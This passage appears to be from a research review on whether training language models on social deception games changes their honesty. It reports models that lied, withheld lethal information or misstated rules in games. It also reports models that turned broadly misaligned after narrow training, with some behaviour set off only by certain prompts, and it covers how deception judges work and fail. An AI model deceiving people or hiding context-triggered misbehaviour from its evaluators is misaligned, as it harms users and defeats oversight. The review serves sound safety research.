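Dubiński and colleagues found that behavior a model learns in one setting can carry over to other settings that resemble it. They repeated the experiment that trains a model on conversations in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. The trained GPT-4.1 again gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the same questions came with a note saying that the user was preparing a class, about 7% of the answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles with such a note, for example, the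 model replied that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

In their most game-like experiment, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions. They instructed it to do so "as if playing a game" and to answer everything else accurately and helpfully. They trained GPT-4.1 in a similar way, with a shorter instruction that didn't mention a game. They then asked both models unrelated open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, with the training instruction still in the prompt. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

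| Model | What it trained on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong answers written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong answers it had written itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Wrong answers written by another model | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same kind, from a model that reasons first, with the reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

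The instruction allowed wrong answers to trivia and nothing else, but training had led the models to misbehave more broadly when given the game-like prompt. If training on Werewolf has the same effect, a model might be honest in ordinary conversation but untrustworthy in conversations that resemble the game, perhaps because the model has to keep a secret or a group is about to vote.

Some results in the table also support the third view. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own words rather than another model's, and GPT-4.1 misbehaved about half as often when it had trained on its own answers. Reasoning also reduced misbehaviour, perhaps because it records an innocent motive, such as that the user wants an incorrect answer. A model that reasons before speaking as a werewolf in Werewolf would usually note that it has to hide its role, which might have the same effect. Dubiński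 and colleagues also suspect that permission works less well for behaviour that models already associate with malice. Models should associate bluffing in a parlour game with malice less strongly than sabotaging someone's code.

It is hard to predict which prompts will trigger behavior learned in training. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, paired with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they asked for its name in the answer format used in training, but without the instruction, it almost never said Hitler. When they added "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies of the model said Hitler up to 90% of the time, while others never did. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the Hitler answer. A second version with a different training instruction produced far fewer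 accidental triggers.

Developers would normally mix game transcripts with much more ordinary data, which can hide the problem instead of solving it. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked to format them like code. To find out whether training on Werewolf has made a model dishonest, researchers would therefore have to test it in situations that resemble the game as well as in ordinary ones.

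This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues, who found that much smaller amounts of bad data reduced honesty, without adding any reminder of the training. Part of the explanation may be that MASK gives the model a reason to lie, so it may detect a weak tendency towards dishonesty that a question about making money would miss. The two groups also used different models and different bad data.

### Lies that the rules don't allow

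The argument from poker applies to werewolves, imposters and Minions, whose roles require them to deceive. But much of the deception in the experiments described earlier came from models whose roles didn't require it. The crewmates in Sarkar and colleagues' study invented sightings, and the model in Piche and colleagues' study misstated the rules to its partner.

El and Zou's prompt told the models writing sales pitches to stay true to the product description, which is the reverse of inoculation. If permission makes a lie less surprising, a prohibition should make it more surprising, and a model that learns to lie anyway may also learn to disregard such instructions. By Tan and colleagues' reasoning, this training should therefore spread further than training on Werewolf. However, the increase in deceptive sales pitches was small, so there may have been little to spread.

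The reasoning also suggests a remedy. Azarbal and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Dubiński and colleagues, collect a model's answers to prompts that discourage bad behaviour, then train the model on those answers as though the prompts had allowed it. Any misconduct in the answers then looks permitted, and the trained model resists misbehaving even when its instructions allow it. For negotiation or sales, a developer could try collecting conversations from a model told to be honest, then training on them with a note that exaggeration was acceptable.

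Insecure code, false trivia and unhelpful medical answers are not social games, so applying these findings to games is reasoning by analogy. Tan and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Dubiński and colleagues trained mainly on fixed sets of examples, and none of them rewarded a model for getting an opponent to believe something. A model that practises against a suspicious opponent may learn something quite different from one that copies wrong answers.

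### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a model specifically to deceive in a game and then measured its honesty outside the game against a suitable control. This is the most important gap in the evidence. The study by He and colleagues came closest, but its model played both sides of the game.

A direct test would train three copies of one model to play as werewolves, with the same rewards but different prompts. Researchers would tell one copy that the rules allow lying, leave this out for another, and tell the last to be truthful. They would train a fourth copy on noughts and crosses for just as long, to measure the effects of game training in general. They would then compare how honest the copies are as ordinary assistants and in situations that resemble the game. If the third view is right, the copy told that it may lie should be as honest an assistant as the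 one that played noughts and crosses. If permission protects honesty, the copy told to be truthful should be the least honest.

Cooperation also needs to be tested outside games, and there is little sign that it has been. The training experiments on social dilemmas mostly checked whether models cooperated with new partners or in similar games. A researcher could instead test whether a model that learned to reciprocate keeps a promise to a customer who has no way to punish it. It might not, since the models that learned to reciprocate in Piche and colleagues' study took advantage of partners who never retaliated.

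The third view is also less reassuring for advocates of cooperation than for people who worry about deception. If a model can learn to lie only in Werewolf, it can also learn to keep its word only when the prompt describes repeated rounds and payoffs. Inoculation suggests that the wording of the prompt affects how far cooperation spreads, too. If the prompt tells players to cooperate, cooperation is unsurprising, so training is less likely to make the model cooperative in general. A developer who wanted cooperation to spread would therefore let the model discover it from the payoffs, whereas stating plainly that the rules allow lying would help confine lying to the game.

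## How manipulation and cooperation are measured

To find out whether game training makes a model dishonest, researchers need a measure that changes only when honesty does. Most current measures also change when a model plays better or when researchers define deception differently. Measures of cooperation have similar problems.

### Winning without deceiving

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) rated models on deception by having them play Among Us, the game of crewmates and imposters described earlier. They used the Elo system, which also ranks chess players. After each game, an imposter's rating $R$ becomes

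$$R' = R + 32\,(S - E)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $E$ is the chance of winning that the players' ratings predict. An imposter that beats equally rated crewmates gains 16 points, whether it talked its way out of an accusation or never spoke. Reasoning models had the highest ratings as imposters, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that AI progress was improving deception more than detection.

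Mirakhor's (2026) thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, checks whether ratings like this reflect deception at all. It introduces AmongUs-X, a version of the game that polls players on whom they suspect before and after each discussion, so researchers can see whether suspicion of the imposter rose or fell, regardless of who won. Mirakhor ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models.

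When different models played each other, a crewmate's rating correlated strongly with its skill at detecting imposters, at 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). An imposter's rating correlated only weakly with its skill at deception, at 0.22, so deception accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings. Survival was a better predictor, at 0.47. Two other rating systems showed the same pattern. Larger open models were better at detection but not at deception, the opposite of what the earlier ratings had suggested.

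The rules help explain this, because an imposter can win by killing efficiently, or by staying alive until time runs out, without changing anyone's mind. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, came to a similar conclusion from 1,100 games of Among Us. The imposters mostly equivocated instead of lying outright. They did so more under pressure, but it rarely helped them win.

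AmongUs-X tested only about 20 models, too few to rule out a moderate link between deceiving and winning. The software also helps imposters lie. After each kill, it supplies an alibi and a menu of three kinds of lie, and a filter rejects self-incriminating statements. Mirakhor added these aids because imposters otherwise confessed or froze when challenged. With the filter on, 55% of imposters' statements contained a deceptive alibi, up from 18%. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model chooses and defends a lie more than its ability to invent one.

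Testing a model only against copies of itself also makes its skill at deception hard to measure. In those games, the models that were best at spotting imposters tended to survive less well as imposters, presumably because their crewmates were equally good at spotting them. If training improved a model's detection and left its deception unchanged, a developer who tested it this way could wrongly conclude that it had become worse at deceiving.

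### Newer models and trained models

A model can also become better at deception without training on games. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which players have special powers and an evil team protects a leader called the Demon. In each of 386 games, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. A gap that size means winning about 92% of games.

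In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil. An evil teammate, whose power would still work after its death, suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then used a power to confirm that it had been evil. This true accusation made the others believe the Demon's false claim about its own role. The Demon became the most trusted player and won.

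The deception is impressive, but the two models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides any games they trained on. The results can't show whether either company used social games in training.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) had models play Secret Hitler without fine-tuning them. Models on the hidden fascist team often gave themselves away, and games were about 40% shorter than games between people. Llama 3.1 70B matched expert players' votes 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a simple rule-based program. Bauer concludes that current architectures "remain ineffective at complex, multi-turn manipulation". But Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and the Clocktower games suggest that this conclusion no longer holds for the strongest models.

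*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) found that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled with its hidden-role game and sometimes announced that they were on the treacherous side. Most of the game-training experiments in earlier sections used models smaller than this. If such a model deceives more successfully after training, it may only have learned to stop announcing its role.

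### What counts as deception

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in a game that assigns no player a deceptive role. Four players choose among four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth 2 points to a player who has the room alone, 1 point each to two who share, and nothing to three or more. A player who enters the fourth, the "death room", loses 1 point. One player knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone knows. The players exchange messages, and then each commits to a room.

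If everyone avoids the death room, at best two players have rooms to themselves and two share, which averages 1.5 points each. If one player enters the death room, the other three can get 2 points each. So the informed player gains about half a point, on average, if somebody else enters it. The prompt tells players to maximise their scores and describes the information as secret, but it doesn't tell anyone to deceive.

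The informed player behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest than the less capable ones.

These figures depend on a broad definition. Casey and colleagues count a player as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another player in 90% of its games, which most people would call deceptive. In 69% of its games, Grok 4.6 stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone else to that room. The researchers classified the informed player's behaviour as a false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge in only one of the 392 games. Counting only that category would put the rate under 1%.

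The choice of definition can reverse a result. In a variation called Aware, the researchers told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly. Deception, broadly defined, fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But the number of games in the false-statement category rose from 1 to 42, mostly because other players asked who had the information and the informed player denied having it. In contrast, a model that He and colleagues trained on hidden-role games replaced falsehoods with evasions.

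The broad measure does seem to capture something beyond this one game, because two methods that researchers had developed on other honesty tests reduced it. Casey and colleagues tried them on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that otherwise deceived in 86% of its games:

- Activation steering pushes a model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty while it runs. At the strongest setting, deception fell to zero.
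- Adversarial honesty training fine-tunes a model to answer honestly even when researchers disturb its inputs. Deception fell to 6%.

Being more honest lowered the model's score. It got a food room to itself in 80% of games without steering or honesty training, 27% with the strongest steering, and 37% after honesty training. Some of that drop may have happened because the other players ran faster and could claim a safe room before the informed player did.

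Another common approach compares what players announce with what they do. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, used a game in which 20 copies of GPT-5 mini build industry and armies, attack their neighbours and use up a shared environment. If the environment runs out, everyone loses. Players could announce whom they would attack next turn, if anyone, and the researchers counted an announcement as a lie if it didn't match the player's next move. By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies when players had no permission to lie, and 65% were lies when the prompt allowed it.

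The 44% probably includes many changes of mind. If a player announces an attack and the target then builds a larger army, calling off the attack is sensible but still counts as a lie. Most mismatches were cancelled attacks or attacks on a different target, while broken promises of peace made up no more than about 2% of announcements. The rise to 65% is more informative, because players in both conditions could change their minds. In Diplomacy, Wongkamjan and colleagues reduced the problem of counting changes of mind as lies by recording players' plans before they negotiated. A message that contradicts the sender's current plan is better evidence of lying than one that contradicts a later move.

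### What the listener ends up believing

Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by its effect on the listener. Suppose a seller is describing a house to a buyer. Let $\phi$ list the truth about the house, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for each it lacks. Let $b_t$ list the probabilities the buyer gives to those features after the seller's $t$-th message, and let $n$ be the number of messages. Deceptive regret is the average amount by which each message changes the buyer's beliefs:

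$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert b_t-b_{t-1}\rVert_1$$

Belief misalignment is how much further from the truth the buyer ends up, again divided by the number of messages:

$$\text{misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert \phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences across all features. The table gives an invented example with one message about a house that has no garage. Its values are shown before the researchers' rescaling to a range of 0 to 1.

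| What the seller does | Buyer's belief in a garage | Regret | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says there is no garage | 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Hints that there is one | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Says there is none, to a buyer who suspects a trick | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

Regret is the same for the honest seller and the misleading one because it measures only how far beliefs move. Misalignment differs between them, and it covers hints as well as outright lies. But silence scores zero, even if the seller knew that the buyer already wrongly believed there was a garage. Grok 4.6 could therefore count as deceptive by the definition in Four Bridges but not by this one. A seller can also offset a false impression with an unrelated truth. If the seller hints at a garage but also mentions a real garden, raising the buyer's belief in the garden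 from 0.5 to 0.9, the total misalignment is zero.

Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate the deceptiveness of 60 conversations to see which measure best matches human judgement. Belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.788, deceptive regret at 0.738, and a count of false statements at 0.609. With only 60 conversations, the margin of error around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead over deceptive regret could be due to chance.

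Regret did surprisingly well for a measure that doesn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Perhaps most large changes of belief in these conversations made beliefs less accurate. Or the raters may have distrusted forceful persuasion even when it was honest, in which case agreement with them is a poor test of whether a measure captures deception. Rating honest and dishonest conversations that change beliefs by the same amount would help decide between these explanations.

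### When a high joint score misleads

A high combined score is the usual evidence that players have learned to cooperate, but players with very different habits can earn the same score. The table shows approximate points per round for three kinds of player in a long prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs.

| Player | With a copy of itself | With a partner that always defects | With a partner that always cooperates |
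|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 3 | about 1 | 3 |
| Cooperates only with partners that punish defection | 3 | about 1 | nearly 5 |

All three look fully cooperative when they play copies of themselves, but the other two columns show that the first is gullible and the third is opportunistic. The models that Piche and colleagues trained to reciprocate resembled the third. Researchers therefore need to test a model with several kinds of partner, including one that can't punish it.

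A model may also cooperate because it learned about the game in training. Olson and colleagues point out that well-known games have so many strategy guides that a model's play may reflect them. Disguising the names of the moves helps, but a model may still recognize the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. A better test is to vary the chance of another round. With these payoffs, retaliation can sustain cooperation only if that chance is at least 50%, so a model that maximizes its own payoff should cooperate more at 80% than at 20%. A model that cooperates equally at both may be generous or may be repeating a familiar strategy, and unfamiliar payoffs could help distinguish the two.

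Players who train together can also develop private conventions. Mirakhor measured this with small neural networks, not language models, in Hanabi, a cooperative game of hints with a maximum score of 25. Players trained with one existing method scored 23.9 with familiar partners, but 3.1 with partners from separate training runs and 1.8 with partners that had also learned from different data. Players trained with Mirakhor's own method scored 24.2, 24.1 and 22.2 in the same three tests. Testing only with familiar partners would have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

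Agents may also achieve high joint scores by harming outsiders, as the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied did. A test for collusion therefore has to include outsiders and record what happens to them.

Even within a group, the result depends on what researchers count. When Bhandary and colleagues let players announce their attacks, the share of games ending in environmental collapse fell from 40% to 7%, and more of the environment survived. But the share of players who survived fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly. Announcements therefore made the group more cooperative as measured by the environment, but not by player survival. Allowing players to lie then improved both measures but also led to more false announcements, so a group can do better while its members become less truthful.

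### Models that recognise a game or a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is playing a game. To study this, Olson and colleagues built LieCraft, a game with the same rules under ten themes, from a fantasy quest to hospital care and policing. Players choose for themselves whether to cooperate or secretly sabotage the group, so their choices measure how inclined they are to sabotage, and their success at it measures their skill.

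The theme made a large difference to how often the models cooperated, but not always in the same direction. Qwen2.5 cooperated 12% of the time in the fantasy theme and 78% of the time on average, as we would expect if it treated betrayal in a fantasy game as harmless. Gemma3-27B cooperated 85% of the time in the fantasy theme but only 12% in the policing theme. A researcher who tested only the fantasy theme would therefore have judged Gemma the more trustworthy of the two. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

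LieCraft also shows why propensity and skill need separate measures. Olson and colleagues tested versions of the open models that had been altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose sabotage much more often, but the altered models were generally worse at achieving their goals. If training changed a model in this way, its win rate could fall even as it became more willing to betray others.

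Models might also detect that they are being tested. Casey and colleagues argue that this would make models behave better than usual, so the true rate of deception could be higher than 73%. But they acknowledge that a model might give consequences less weight in a game than in real use, which would make the true rate lower. Nobody knows which effect is larger. When the researchers told the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's deception rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%. The other models may have ignored the death because it was pretend, or because they were playing only for score.

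Game training makes this problem worse, because a model that has played thousands of rounds of Werewolf has had a lot of practice recognising the game. Researchers could compare its behaviour across versions that keep the same incentives but change the theme, including some that look like ordinary work.

### Model judges and model listeners

Reading thousands of conversations takes a lot of work, so researchers usually ask another model to decide which messages are deceptive. Casey and colleagues took more care than most. They used three judges from different companies, none of which they were testing as a player, because models tend to favour their own writing. The judges labelled each message without knowing the players' roles, which room was deadly or how the game ended. A program then combined the labels with the facts of the game to put each game in a category. The three judges' labels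 led to the same category in 88% of the games. Three people who checked 24 games agreed with the final category 85% of the time on average.

That accuracy is good enough only when deception is common. Suppose a judge catches 80% of deceptive sales pitches and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 1% of pitches are deceptive, the judge flags about 2.8% of all pitches. If training doubles the true rate to 2%, the judge flags about 3.6%, an increase of less than a third. The sales pitches in El and Zou's experiments had flag rates in this range, so small increases or decreases there are hard to interpret.

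Asking the models whether they are being deceptive doesn't solve the problem. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), models playing Werewolf privately reported whether each of their statements was deceptive. Werewolves labelled 56 of 74 statements deceptive (76%), and ordinary villagers 107 of 150 (71%). The villagers seem to have counted hedging and omission as deception. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper's abstract gives much larger totals, but self-reports that barely separate villagers from werewolves aren't much use as a measure of deception.

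Mistakes can also look like lies. Players of Among Us often referred to rooms they had never visited until Mirakhor gave them a structured record of what they had seen, which cut the rate of such hallucinations from about 65% to 8%. A judge that compared statements with the facts would have counted many of these errors as deception, even when crewmates made them.

Models also usually play the listeners, and the choice of model affects the results. In Four Bridges, honest warnings often failed because the other players doubted them. Claude Opus 5 expressed doubt about 84% of the honest warnings it received. Players who voiced doubts entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't. As a result, at least one player entered the death room in 81% of the games in which the informed player openly identified it. A measure based on what happens to listeners would have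 made many honest players look almost as harmful as deceptive ones.

In the separate experiments on honesty methods, the listeners were copies of Gemma 4, which were quicker to trust a warning but still reacted to its style. The steered model and the model with honesty training were almost equally honest, but they affected these listeners differently. The steered model wrote longer warnings, which only 4% of listeners questioned, and no one entered the death room in any of its games. The model with honesty training wrote short warnings, which 37% of listeners questioned, and someone entered the death room in 22% of its games.

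People may react differently from either set of models. The people who rated conversations for Abdulhai and colleagues had not taken part in them. In He and colleagues' honesty test, the same model was both customer and judge, so as judge it could miss the same things it tended to miss as customer.

### Controls for a training study

To show whether game training changes honesty, the experiment outlined at the end of the previous section would need to avoid the measurement problems above.

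To separate talk from other skills, researchers could have the trained model choose the moves and votes while the untrained model writes the messages. Suppose an imposter wins 40% of its games before training and 60% after. If the combination wins 58%, training has mostly improved the choice of moves and votes. If it wins 42%, most of the improvement depends on the trained model's messages. Researchers could then test whether those messages mislead anyone by asking the other players what they believe before and after each one.

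Researchers should report false statements, misleading hints, silence and broken promises separately, so that readers can apply their own definition. They also need to count honest mistakes, for example by checking how often the model gets facts wrong when it has nothing to gain. The final test should use a different measure from the one that supplied the reward, with a different judge and different listeners.

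Tests of how well a model detects liars should also report how often it accuses honest players, because a model can catch every liar by accusing everybody. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) makes detection harder by adding a third side, the Jester, which benefits from the suspicion that werewolves try to avoid. Villagers then have to work out both who is being deceptive and which deceiver to act against.

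To measure cooperation, researchers should test the trained model with unfamiliar partners, including some that exploit it and some that it could safely exploit. They should also vary the game's payoffs and theme, and record losses to people outside the group.

The study also needs enough replies and enough training runs. Even with a perfect judge, researchers would need about 3,800 replies from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deceptive replies from 2% to 3%. El and Zou had 1,024 sales pitches from each. More replies don't make up for having only one training run, because they show how that one model behaves, not what the training usually does. For example, when He and colleagues repeated their main run, the repeat ended with no gain on unfamiliar games. Several complete runs of each version would show whether a difference in honesty comes from the games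 or from chance.

People should also take part as listeners, with their consent and a full explanation afterwards. Researchers should tell only some of them that the model may have a reason to mislead them, because a customer usually has less warning than a Werewolf player. The researchers could ask participants what they believe before the conversation, after it, and again once they have had time to look things up.
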